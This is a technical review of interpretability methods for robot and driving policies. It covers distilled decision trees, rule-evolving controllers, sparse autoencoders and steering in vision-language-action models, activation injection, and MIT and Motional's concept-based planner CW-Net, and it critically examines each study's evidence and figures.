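An ordinary decision tree tests one reading at a time, which suits some control problems badly. The pendulum formula at the start of the report adds a multiple of the tilt to a multiple of the tilt rate, so the boundary between pushing left and pushing right is a slanted line on a plot of the two readings. An ordinary tree can only approximate this line with a staircase of small steps, and each step requires more branches.

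Al-Tamari and Kadour solved this problem for a simulated pendulum by giving the tree an extra input, the tilt plus a multiple of the tilt rate. With this input, a tree at most seven questions deep kept the rod up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs, as the original network had. Both controllers earned the maximum reward, which was 1 for every step with the rod up, but they moved the cart very differently. The network made small, smooth corrections and held the rod nearly still. The tree could only choose from a fixed set of forces, so it switched rapidly between hard pushes in opposite directions, and the rod swung back and forth.

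This switching would wear out the motors and gears of a real robot, but the reward did not penalize it. The paper reports a swing of about 0.5 radian on either side, which can't be right, because a run ends when the tilt exceeds 0.209 radian. It also treats the successful runs as mathematical proof that the tilt stays within bounds, although 50 simulated runs cannot prove this.

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) changes the tree itself. Each question can combine several readings in a weighted sum, and each leaf contains a linear formula instead of a fixed command, so the output can vary smoothly. The method then merges neighbouring regions if one formula fits both nearly as well. In one example, Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and two rules reproduced the original policy's performance. In one region the command is 0.8 × position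 + 0.4, and in the other it is 0.6 × position − 0.5 × speed − 0.9, with the readings rescaled.

They tested the method on nine simulated tasks. The hardest was HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, which has 17 readings and six motor commands. ORCAID usually matched or beat the other methods with a smaller model. Ordinary trees sometimes earned less than 75 per cent of the original policy's return. A lower average error in the commands did not always mean a higher return, because small errors accumulated during a run.

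The rules also exposed weaknesses in the original policies. The researchers took a rule for one side of a symmetrical task, mirrored it, and let it override the policy on the other side. On a double pendulum, this raised the return by up to 5 per cent. Such an improvement shows that the policy handled one side worse than it could have, and engineers can find this weakness without knowing what caused it.

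Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started with ordinary trees of up to 1,024 leaves and then cut them down. Before any cutting, the trees did about as well as the networks on simple tasks and much worse on the harder ones:

| Simulated task | Network's return | Tree's return | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 | 98% |
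| Swimming | 355 | 355 | 100% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 262 | 236 | 90% |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 | 56% |
| Walking (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 | 46% |

Their most successful pruning method removes the branches that the robot uses least, runs the smaller tree and keeps the cut only if the return stays above a limit. They call this a non-inferiority test, but it uses a threshold rather than a statistical test. Each cut is also judged against the previous tree, so the limit falls as the return falls. Suppose the original tree earns 200, each cut may lower the return by up to 10, and the final floor is 140. If the first cut lowers the return to 192, the next may lower it to 182, and so on down to 140. The final tree can therefore be much worse than the original even though each cut lowers the return only slightly.

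For the spacecraft, the tree's return fell to 52 per cent of the network's at 116 leaves but was 78 per cent at 32 leaves. Scores varied so much between landings that some of this difference may be due to chance. Ringer and Tokic also point out that some rarely used branches are essential. A walking robot might need one to deal with a hard shove, and the test would preserve that branch only if the trial runs included hard shoves.

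### Whether people can use the result

Most of these studies count leaves or coefficients and assume that a smaller model is easier to understand. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also had six language models judge the explanations. The models chose ORCAID's rules over ordinary trees on seven of the nine tasks and split evenly on the other two. The researchers say future work must establish whether people would agree.

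Qian and colleagues did test people, giving 50 participants a decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man and four game situations, and asking which action the tree would choose. They published charts of the answers and trust ratings but no overall accuracy. The four printed questions also omit the feature that the printed tree checks first, so it is hard to say what a correct answer would show. The printed trees stop after three checks, whereas the scores come from the full trees. Following a tree to its leaf only tests whether a person can read the tree, not whether they can predict what the original policy will do.

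A tree can also be hard to read because of its input features. For the Atari games, a neural network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and the tree uses only these. One path through the tree leads to action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. These comparisons are easy to check, but nobody knows what feature 13 measures, so most of the opacity is now in the network that computes the features. In LunarLander the inputs are physical quantities such as vertical speed, so people can understand the same kind of rule.

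### Controllers that are readable from the start

Engineers who never train a network don't have to check whether a tree matches it. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves the rules directly. The method starts with 200 random rule lists, tests each one, and combines and alters the best to make the next generation. A list's score is its average return minus a penalty for every condition it contains. For balancing a pole on a cart, the search produced a single rule, which pushes right if the tilt is above −0.02 and the tilt rate is above −0.30, and otherwise pushes left. This rule earned the maximum return of 500.

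On a version of Mountain Car with three possible actions, a set of five rules scored −88.7 and a neural network trained by a standard method scored −108.2 (closer to zero is better). On Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that has to swing upwards, a set of three rules scored −75.1 and the network scored −94.2. These figures come from typical single runs, and the network might have improved with more training.

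The five Mountain Car rules reduce to one, which is to push in the direction the car is already moving. The first rule pushes right whenever the car is moving right, and the other four amount to pushing left for every position and speed the car can reach before the run ends. An engineer can work this out with a pencil in a few minutes, but could hardly do the same with the network's thousands of weights.

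For walking robots, engineers can build a controller from parts with known functions and use reinforcement learning to set them. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion using Bio-Inspired Neural Networks with Intrinsic Rhythmicity*, gave each of the 12 joints of a simulated four-legged robot its own rhythm generator. Leaving out some corrections, a joint's command is

r cos θ + offset

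where the phase θ advances at a set frequency and the amplitude r sets the size of the swing. An engineer can read the stepping frequency directly from the controller. It rose from 1.1 steps per second at a speed of one metre per second to 2.8 at three metres per second. When the researchers fixed the frequency at 1.5, the robot could not reach four metres per second, which is good evidence that the frequency does what its name suggests.

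An ordinary network with two layers of 256 units still sets the frequency, amplitude and offset from the sensor readings. The engineer can see that the robot is stepping faster but not which reading caused it. The network can also change the offset at every step, so during a stumble much of the movement may come from the offset rather than the readable rhythm.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Growable and Interpretable Neural Control with Online Continual Learning*, made more of the controller readable and ran it on a real six-legged robot. Each skill, such as walking on the flat or climbing a slope, has its own ring of units that switch on in turn. Each unit activates one pose, and the weights from that pose to the 18 motors are the target joint angles. A weight of −0.8 means that the joint moves towards −0.8 while the pose is active. A skill has about 200 adjustable numbers,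 and the robot learned several skills within an hour. The drawback is that the designers decided beforehand that movement consists of repeating sequences of poses. That assumption suits walking well, but it would probably not suit an arm that has to sort unfamiliar objects.

### Whether to replace opaque policies

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist (not the Rudin who trained the ANYmal robot), argued for readable models in her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. An explanation that differs from the original model must be wrong in some cases, she wrote, and one that never differed would make the original unnecessary. She also disputed the belief that readable models have to be less accurate, at least where the inputs are well-organised and meaningful. Her main examples were predictions about people,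 such as whether a defendant will reoffend, not the control of machines.

Her first point mostly applies to robots too. If a distilled tree works well enough to trust as an explanation, engineers should at least ask why they don't install the tree itself. Her second point is harder to apply. Dispoto and colleagues write that practitioners in critical settings often choose a simpler policy even though it performs worse. A walking controller that loses half its return, as Ringer and Tokic's tree did, may fall more often and could land on someone, so a readable controller is not necessarily safer than an opaque one. Ringer and Tokic add that trees extracted from networks are often still too large to understand.

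These losses don't show that every readable controller must perform badly. Ringer and Tokic's trees had to imitate a network using only fixed commands and a limited number of questions, each about a single reading. On HalfCheetah, ORCAID did substantially better than ordinary trees by using slanted boundaries and formulas. But it is questionable whether the result is still readable. The HalfCheetah rules have several regions, and before simplification each region has six formulas with up to 18 numbers each, or up to 108 numbers per region.

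The answer probably depends on the inputs and the task. Where a few physical readings determine the right action, Rudin's case looks strong, and engineers should try a readable controller before training a network. The evidence for distillation doesn't yet extend to the robots that people most want to understand. All the distillation results here come from simulations, games or financial data, and none of the robot tasks used more than 17 physical readings. The ANYmal policy that learned to climb stairs received 108 terrain measurements in addition to its other inputs. If a robot uses a camera, a network has to reduce the image to a few quantities before any rule can use them, and the rules are only as readable as those quantities.

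## Finding and altering features inside large robot models

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are the largest robot policies. Researchers have begun to look inside them for the quantities they extract from camera images, and to change those quantities while the robot moves. The VLAs in these studies learned to act mainly from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The largest study, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), covers five VLAs and more than 420,000 rollouts, nearly all in simulation.

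### From a camera image to a motor command

Most VLAs start as a vision-language model, which divides each image into patches and the instruction into words or parts of words. The model turns each piece, called a token, into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the current lists to compute a change, combining information from different tokens, and adds that change to the lists.

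Developers then add a way of producing actions. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, uses the language model itself to produce them. It divides the range of each motor command into 256 bins and picks a bin for each of seven commands, one after another, much as it would pick words. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, uses a separate 18-layer network called an action expert, which draws on the language model at every layer and produces 50 future actions at once. In simulation, each action has seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it.

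The action expert uses flow matching, which starts with random numbers and changes them in ten small steps until they form a sensible sequence of 50 actions. At each step, every layer of the expert has 1,024 activations for each action, or 51,200 per layer, so nobody can learn much by reading them one at a time.

### Rewriting activations as a few features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features chosen from a large dictionary. The hope is that a feature will match something people can name, such as a closing gripper, even where single activations do not. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of these autoencoders. For a list of activations h, they compute

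z = TopK(W(h − b))

ĥ = Wᵀz + b

The first line is the encoder. Each row of W is the direction of one feature, and the multiplication measures how strongly the activations point that way. TopK keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the directions of the remaining features, each weighted by its strength. Training adjusts W and the offset b to make the squared error |h − ĥ|² small, with an extra term that brings unused features back into use. Grant and colleagues set k to 64 and made the dictionary four or eight times as long as the list of activations.

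Suppose a layer has only two activations, 3.1 and 3.9, with b at zero and k at 1. The dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder computes 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98 (0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.9), and keeps only the largest. The decoder returns 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98), so one feature represents both activations with a small error.

Training does not label the features, so Grant and colleagues looked for ones that were more active in tasks involving a given concept, such as opening something or moving a bowl, than in other tasks. They found features for 79 concepts. But if the bowl always stood in about the same place during training, a "bowl" feature could equally be a feature for that part of the table.

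### Accurate reconstructions that stop the robot

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by using R² to measure how closely its reconstructions match the original activations. A stricter test replaces the activations with the reconstructions while the robot works, and the two tests can give very different results.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 89.9 per cent of rollouts without an autoencoder. When Grant and colleagues reconstructed the activations of each action token separately, success fell to 81.3 per cent. When they instead averaged the activations over the 50 action tokens before encoding and wrote the same reconstruction back to every position, success fell to 3.3 per cent, even though the R² was still above 0.95.

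For example, if two tokens have activations of 1 and 3, an autoencoder can reconstruct their average, 2, perfectly. But writing 2 in both positions removes the difference between an early action and a late one, perhaps between approaching a cup and gripping it. The autoencoder was trained to reproduce the average, so the high R² probably measures how well it did that and doesn't count the loss of information that stopped the robot.

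Averaging did not harm every model. SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, did about equally well with and without it, and X-VLA, with about a billion, succeeded more often with averaging (80 per cent) than without (51 per cent). The damage also depended on how the researchers returned the result to the network. In single tests on three other models, including X-VLA, most of the damage disappeared when they kept the original activations and added only the autoencoder's edit. They did not try this with averaging on π0.5.

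Even without averaging, an accurate reconstruction can make a policy fail. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on several layers of OpenVLA and π0.5. In a middle layer of OpenVLA, the reconstruction explained 99.9 per cent of the variance in the activations, but the success rate fell from 68 per cent to zero. In the last layer of π0.5's action expert, the reconstruction explained only 95.9 per cent, yet the robot succeeded about as often as before.

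Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenVLA's bins. A small error can move a command into the wrong bin, which then affects the commands that follow. Robots that failed usually almost stopped moving. The next camera image was then much the same as the last, so nothing prompted the policy to move again.

Explained variance also gives little weight to activations that hardly vary. If one direction accounts for 99 per cent of the variance and another for 1 per cent, an autoencoder that loses the second direction still scores 0.99, even if the gripper depends entirely on it. Engineers should therefore run the robot on the reconstructions before they rely on an autoencoder's features. If the robot still works, the reconstructions have kept the information it needs, although people may have mislabelled the features.

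### Steering speed, height and choice of object

Steering means changing the activations along a chosen direction while the policy runs. With d for a feature's direction, the simplest version is

h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength. Researchers can also scale a feature that is already active:

h′ = h + (α − 1)zd

Here z is the feature's current strength, so an α of 0 removes the feature, 1 changes nothing and 2 doubles it. In the example above, an α of 1.5 changes the activations from (3.1, 3.9) to about (4.59, 5.89). This version keeps the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Unlike adding the direction, it cannot switch on an inactive feature, because z is then zero.

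Researchers can also steer a model without an autoencoder. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) worked with single neurons. Each neuron in certain parts of the network adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations, multiplied by how active the neuron is. The researchers compared these lists with the model's vocabulary to find the words each list matched most closely. For one neuron in the language model that π0.5 is also built on, the top words included "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". They then picked groups of neurons whose words related to "fast", "slow", "high" or "low" and held their activity at a fixed value.

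In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved on average 28 per cent further with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. The effect sizes ranged from slightly negative to large, so the effect seems to have been reversed in at least one setting. Häon and colleagues also tested π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5, on a real UR5 arm. They had trained it on demonstrations that varied in speed or lifting height, with instructions that mentioned neither. The "low" neurons produced the lowest lifts and the "slow" neurons the shortest movements, while "high" and "fast" made little difference. Random neurons also had little effect, which suggests that the words helped to find relevant neurons.

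The test of speed was weaker than the test of height because the arm carried out only the unsteered commands. For each kind of steering, the researchers computed the arm's next movement, and they showed that steering for slowness made this predicted movement shorter. They did not show that a steered arm would take longer to finish the task. A slower arm would soon receive different camera images, and the policy might respond to them by speeding up.

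Jin and colleagues tried the same method on colour. A real arm running π0.5 had to approach a cluster of red or yellow chips. Steering with neurons whose words related to "red" or "yellow" did not consistently move the arm towards that colour, and naming the colour in the instruction worked better. For speed and height, however, Häon and colleagues had found that steering had more effect than extra words. The difference may be because the policy can move slowly anywhere, but has to find the red chips in the image before it can move towards them.

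Other groups had more success with objects. As Grant and colleagues describe it, Swann and colleagues (2026) used autoencoder features of π0.5 to influence which object a real arm chose when it had no instruction. Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026) used linear probes, making the smallest change to the activations that would produce the desired probe reading. This changed how the arm grasped and which object it chose. Both groups used DROID, a standard robot-arm set-up. Swann and colleagues' task was probably easier because their steering had no competing instruction to overcome.

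### Choosing features by what happens on the table

Swann and colleagues labelled features by comparing their activity with video of the robot, which takes a person's time for every feature. Jin and colleagues developed a procedure that first finds events in the robot's movement and then scores every feature against them:

1. Reduce the gripper's path to the fewest points that, joined by straight lines, stay close to the original path.
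2. Group similar points from different rollouts of the same task, using the camera images, the robot's position and the stage of the task. Each group is an event, such as the moment of grasping.
3. Give a feature a high score if its activity briefly peaks, rises or falls near an event.
4. Remove the highest-scoring features one at a time and run the robot.

They compared these features with the ones that were most active on average and with a random selection. These are the success rates after they removed a single feature, averaged over the selected features:

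| Location of the features | No change | Linked to events | Most active on average | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, language model (layer 11) | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert (layer 11) | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, linking features to events helped to find those that the policy depends on. In π0.5's language model, removing one feature hardly mattered, perhaps because other features carry the same information. In the action expert, removing almost any strongly active feature stopped the robot. That result doesn't reveal much about what the feature does, since cutting the power cable would also stop the robot without showing where it calculates its grasp. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, features chosen for one task mattered about as much to another, so they may belong to movements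 that many tasks share.

Scaling a feature moderately gave better evidence of a specific effect than a collapse, because the rest of the behaviour survived. Jin and colleagues tested three high-scoring and three random features of the action expert on two simulated tasks that involve placing a bowl. On each task, setting α to 1.5 for one feature made the robot lift the bowl higher (by 6.1 and 7.2 centimetres), and the robot completed every trial (30 and 20). However, one of the two features came from the random selection, so the event scores had not been needed to find it.

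On the real arm with the coloured chips, suppressing a feature in the last layer of the action expert kept the gripper further from the colour named in the instruction, but did not reliably send the arm to the other colour. The researchers limited the range of α because aggressive changes can cause large movements that endanger the robot and people nearby.

### Copying one task's activations into another

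Steering a feature will not show whether it follows an object or the place where the object usually stood. Grant and colleagues therefore replaced whole layers of activations, which they call activation injection. They recorded a successful rollout of task A, then ran the robot on task B and, at every time step t, overwrote the chosen layers:

H(B, t) ← H(A, t)

In π0.5, researchers overwrote the activations in the last two layers of the action expert for all 50 action tokens. They reasoned that if the inserted activations represent a goal, such as picking up the soup, the robot should look for the soup in the new scene, and if they represent a path, the robot should repeat it. In simulation, π0.5 followed task A's path in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes.

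To decide which task the robot followed, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two actions point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They subtracted the injected action's similarity to the original action of task B from its similarity to that of task A:

Δ = cos(injected, A) − cos(injected, B)

If the similarities are 0.90 and 0.20, Δ is 0.70 and the action counts for task A. If they are 0.61 and 0.58, Δ is only 0.03. The main measure, the override rate, is the share of actions that favour task A, leaving out ties, where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05.

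Leaving out ties can change the result a great deal. Suppose 39 of 100 comparisons clearly favour task A, one clearly favours task B and 60 are ties. The override rate is 39 out of 40, or 97.5 per cent. If 15 of the ties lean slightly towards task A, counting every comparison with a positive Δ gives only 54 per cent. Grant and colleagues also report rates that include ties:

| Model | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties |
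|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers instead of bins, and GR00T N1.5 is a VLA for humanoid robots. For X-VLA and GR00T, the last column compares the gripper's velocity instead of the action, so ties explain only part of the difference between the columns. X-VLA's rate is 39.5 per cent when measured by its actions with ties included. Ties barely affect the result for π0.5, because they made up only 0.3 per cent of its comparisons.

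SmolVLA's 52.1 per cent is harder to compare with π0.5's 99.6. It averages two different tests, one that injected activations into the action expert (78.6 per cent) and one that injected them into the language model (25.6 per cent). π0.5's figure comes from the action expert alone. The researchers also overwrote only part of what each SmolVLA layer computes. Some of the gap comes from these differences in the test, though SmolVLA may well also resist injection better than π0.5.

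### Testing the case for fixed coordinates

Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 learned movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. Their most striking evidence comes from a real UR10e arm, for which they trained π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven table-top tasks. They then injected activations from one task into another. When the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, activations from the block-stacking task made the arm stack the blocks in all 26 rollouts. When the two tasks were swapped, the arm moved the toy in 18 of 26 rollouts and failed to grasp it in the other 8. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task.

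The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recorded run. In all 50 rollouts, the injected arm grasped once and released at the recorded position. When nothing was there, it closed its gripper on air. When the researchers had swapped two blocks, it stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order.

This shows that the injected activations encode a particular movement, but any policy would probably produce the same result, including one that tracks objects perfectly. Suppose researchers record such a policy's activations during a run with a cup on the left. By the last two layers, the policy has already located the cup and computed a leftward movement. If the researchers copy those layers' activations into a run with the cup on the right, the arm will move left, because almost no computation remains that could take the new scene into account.

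Grant and colleagues' own checks support this reading. When they copied the random starting numbers for flow matching along with the activations, the simulated policy returned exactly the recorded action. Injection at these layers is therefore much like playing back recorded motor commands. They also cut π0.5's training demonstrations from 1,693 to 168, and the injected activations still determined the policy's actions in all 54 episodes. They infer that a shortage of training data doesn't cause the effect. The same result would be expected if the overwriting itself produces the effect.

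In the main simulated tests, the researchers copied the steps from a recorded run but not its starting numbers. If the recorded run went from 0.9 to 0.2, the copied steps add −0.7, so a new run that starts at −0.4 ends at −1.1 instead of 0.2. In two checks, this kind of error was about two times and nearly four times the size of the action itself. The researchers corrected it on the real arm, where it had caused visible problems. The simulated robots therefore did not follow an exact copy of the path, although their movements resembled task A's much more than task B's.

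The override rate is also a loose measure of whether the robot follows a path. When the researchers shuffled the recorded time steps, between 70 and 87 per cent of π0.5's episodes still counted as following task A. In a stricter comparison of the whole path's shape, task A was the better match in 91 per cent of episodes on one group of tasks, but in only 46 per cent of the 24 episodes on long tasks. Injecting random numbers of the same size gave a rate close to chance, so the recorded activations clearly matter, but recorded motor commands would also do better than random numbers.

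The best evidence about fixed coordinates comes from robots without injection, and it is mixed. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues (2025) in which π0.5's success rate fell from at least 92 per cent to at most 38 per cent when objects stood in new positions. In their own simulations, π0.5 failed one task in all 25 layouts of a consecutive series, but succeeded in 23 of the 25 layouts on one side of that series and 20 of the 25 on the other. A policy that repeats fixed movements could fail this way, but so could one that tries to follow objects and locates them badly in unfamiliar places. On the real arm, the policy without injection reached for the object in its new position.

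The evidence doesn't yet show that π0.5 simply repeats movements tied to fixed coordinates. Engineers could test this more directly by moving an object without changing any activations and recording whether the gripper goes to the old position, the new one or somewhere between. Grant and colleagues suggest another test, shifting the entire simulated world. This would distinguish positions fixed in the workspace from positions measured relative to the scene, which they acknowledge their experiments cannot do.

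### Supplying a goal without an instruction

Changing the network at an earlier layer is more informative, because the policy still has to find the object and plan the movement. Grant and colleagues used scenes that allowed several tasks and replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words of the same length. They then added one direction to the filler's activations in an early layer of π0.5's language model. This direction was the average difference between the activations for the real instruction and the filler.

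With the filler alone, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 rollouts. With the added direction it completed 113, compared with 139 for the real instruction. It completed 6 with a random direction of the same size and 2 with a direction taken from another task. This is good evidence that the direction contains the goal in a form that later layers use. Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not on OpenVLA-OFT. The researchers computed each edit from rollouts in the same scene and did not test whether it could override a different instruction.

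A robot may not obey an instruction even when the instruction can be read from its activations. A linear probe could tell the types of instruction apart with over 99 per cent accuracy in every VLA tested. But when Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 rollouts. An empty instruction reduced its success rate from 93 to 6 per cent when several tasks were possible in the same scene, but only from 91 to 32 per cent when the objects gave a better clue to the task.

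### Comparing a model before and after training

Comparing a robot's network before and after it learns a new movement through reinforcement learning might show what changed. The feature studies described here compare models before and after training on demonstrations, but none does so for reinforcement learning.

Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST with a copy trained further on demonstrations from the DROID robots. Almost all of the largest changes in the tokens that the neurons favour involved the special tokens that stand for actions. Words common in the robots' instructions became only slightly more frequent. Grant and colleagues gave the same images to OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT and compared the average activations in each layer. The cosine similarity was above 0.999 from the second layer to the middle of the network, and between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. Both results suggest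 that learning to produce actions mainly changes the parts of a network closest to the output, but reinforcement learning could have a different effect.

The can-pushing robot in Li and colleagues' work would be a good subject for a comparison, because it learned to lift the can from demonstrations and to push it through reinforcement learning. Researchers would have to give both versions of the network the same recorded observations. Otherwise, the activations would differ simply because one robot was holding the can and the other was sliding it.

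The researchers would also have to check that an autoencoder trained on one version still works on the other. Grant and colleagues trained an autoencoder on X-VLA's activations in LIBERO, where its R² was 0.99, but its R² was only 0.34 on activations from a different simulated robot. Even if the two versions were highly similar, the remaining difference could matter, since a small change in the activations can be enough to stop OpenVLA. If a feature did differ, they could scale it in the trained network and see whether the robot goes back to lifting the can.

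## Making a planner decide through human concepts

Researchers who find a feature inside a VLA then have to work out what it means. Another approach is to choose the meanings first and rebuild the network so that its decisions depend on them. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a self-driving car company, did this with a car's planner, the part that decides where to drive next. They call the result the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes it, and *Nature* published the final paper on 2 September 2026.

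The original planner learned from human driving rather than by trial and error, so the results are not about reinforcement learning. It chooses actions by comparing learned rewards, but a neural network outputs each reward as a single number, with no indication of what raised or lowered it.

### Replacing the reward layer

The planner considers a set of candidate trajectories, each a path that the car could follow over the next seconds. For trajectory i, the network turns the path and its surroundings into a list of activations, zᵢ, and a final layer turns this list into a reward:

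rᵢ = R(zᵢ)

The car follows the trajectory with the highest reward. The planner acquired R through inverse reinforcement learning, so it favours trajectories like those that human drivers chose. CW-Net changes the last part of this calculation:

1. Remove the final layer R and keep the network that produces the activations.
2. Insert a classifier C that turns the activations into scores between 0 and 1 for concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle".
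3. Add a new final layer R′ that computes the reward from the concept scores and nothing else, so that r′ᵢ = R′(C(zᵢ)).
4. Train the new parts so that the scores match labels for each scene and the chosen trajectory matches the original planner's choice.

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data consisted of 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts.

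Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the new reward is a weighted sum of three concepts and the car has two options:

| Concept | Weight | Score if the car drives on | Score if the car stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making progress | +2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | −5 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Close to cyclist | −8 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Reward | | −1.86 | −0.46 |

The car stops. If the first trajectory's score for approaching a stopped vehicle fell from 0.70 to 0.10, the reward for driving on would rise to 1.14 and the car would continue. An engineer can therefore change this one number to show that the score caused the stop. A linear probe does not allow this, because it reads the activations but is not part of the calculation.

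Step 4 makes the new planner an imitation of the old one, much like the distilled trees described earlier. Unlike those trees, this imitation drives the car, so an engineer who reads it is reading the planner in use. It apparently drives about as well. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports a difference in driving capability of less than 1 per cent compared with leading driving algorithms. A small average difference could still hide larger ones in rare situations.

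### Three stops on a test track

Kenny and colleagues installed the system in a Motional test car and drove it on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel. The planner was an experimental version with known gaps. In three situations, the car stopped for a reason other than the obvious one.

In the first, the car stopped near a drop-off zone, which seemed to be the reason, but the concept scores pointed to the vehicles parked nearby. This test used a variant of CW-Net in which the classifier ran alongside the original planner and did not influence the car. Like a probe's readings, its scores could be high for parked vehicles that had nothing to do with the stop. A direct test would be to move the vehicles and leave the drop-off zone as it was.

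In the second situation, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The researchers removed the cone, and the car still stopped at the same place. The display showed a high score for approaching a stopped vehicle, although there was none. Removing the cone provided the stronger evidence, because it ruled out the driver's explanation regardless of what the display showed. The display was useful for deciding what to investigate next. Tomov adds that the false detection came from the planner's past training data, which is plausible, but neither the display nor the cone's removal could establish this.

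The third stop is the most worrying. The car consistently stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the cyclist score was low, and the driver became more cautious around the cyclist. Later analysis found that the planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate rule-based system had braked.

The published accounts differ on what went wrong. MIT News writes that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, a news report on the *Nature* paper, reports that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist but the planner wasn't set up to receive that information. Tomov's account agrees with The Rundown's. An engineer needs to know which account is right, because replacing a sensor wouldn't fix a planner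 that doesn't receive what the perception system detects.

Tomov also writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. This stop is a counterexample, since no concept triggered it. CW-Net can explain only the planner's choice, and a robot with several layers of control may do something else. A driver who took the highest concept score as the reason for the stop would have been wrong.

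### When the score is a false alarm

MIT News quotes Kenny as saying that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions". This is true of the main version of the system in the sense that the decision passes through the concept scores. But a driver who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" will also assume that the score is related to a stopped vehicle, which the architecture doesn't guarantee.

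In the preprint, the classifier detected 77 per cent of real cases (its recall), and 23 per cent of its detections were correct (its precision). If a concept applied in 100 of 10,000 scenes, a classifier with these figures would detect 77 of the 100 and also raise about 258 false alarms. It would be wrong in only 2.6 per cent of the scenes without the concept, but about three in four of its detections would be false.

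Some concepts did worse than the average, with a precision of 0.20 for a stopped vehicle and 0.10 for being close to a vehicle. Some of these errors may be harmless. If the labels define "close" as less than five metres, for example, a classifier that responds at six metres makes an error that hardly matters to the driver. The phantom vehicle near the cone was a more serious error, because the score contributed to the planner's decision but nobody could tell from the label what had raised the score.

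The classifier's precision for cyclists was zero, meaning it did not correctly detect any. This is probably because it uses the planner's activations, and the planner received no information about cyclists. The score on the track would therefore have been just as low for any other cyclist, but it still gave the driver a correct warning. If a planner did receive information about cyclists, a low score could mislead the driver into concluding that the planner ignores them, when it might be responding to them through another concept, such as "close to vehicle".

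These figures come from the preprint, and the published version may have a better classifier. The Rundown notes that its supplementary results still show classification errors.

### How other information gets into the scores

CW-Net is a concept bottleneck model, a type of model that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. One network predicts concepts from the input, and a second predicts the answer from those concepts. According to *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), the main attraction is that a supervisor can correct a wrong concept and the model then updates its answer. In a car, an engineer could raise the cyclist score by hand and check whether the planner brakes.

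This works only if the second network uses each score according to its label. Leakage occurs when a score also carries other information that helps with the task. Suppose the label "close to vehicle" covers both parked and moving vehicles. The classifier might give parked vehicles a score of 0.7 and moving ones 0.9. Both are correct detections, but the final layer can learn to brake harder at 0.9. A driver who saw 70 per cent and then 90 per cent would conclude that the system was more certain the second time, when the difference reflects whether the vehicle is moving. An engineer who corrected the 0.7 to 1.0, to confirm that a parked vehicle was there, would make the car brake as if for a moving one.

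One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the final layer. Researchers call the rounded scores hard concepts and the unrounded probabilities soft concepts. With hard concepts, the parked and the moving vehicle both score 1, which removes the extra information but may make the model less accurate. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that the most accurate models use soft concepts, and that models whose two parts learn separately, using true concept labels, can do worse than an ordinary network.

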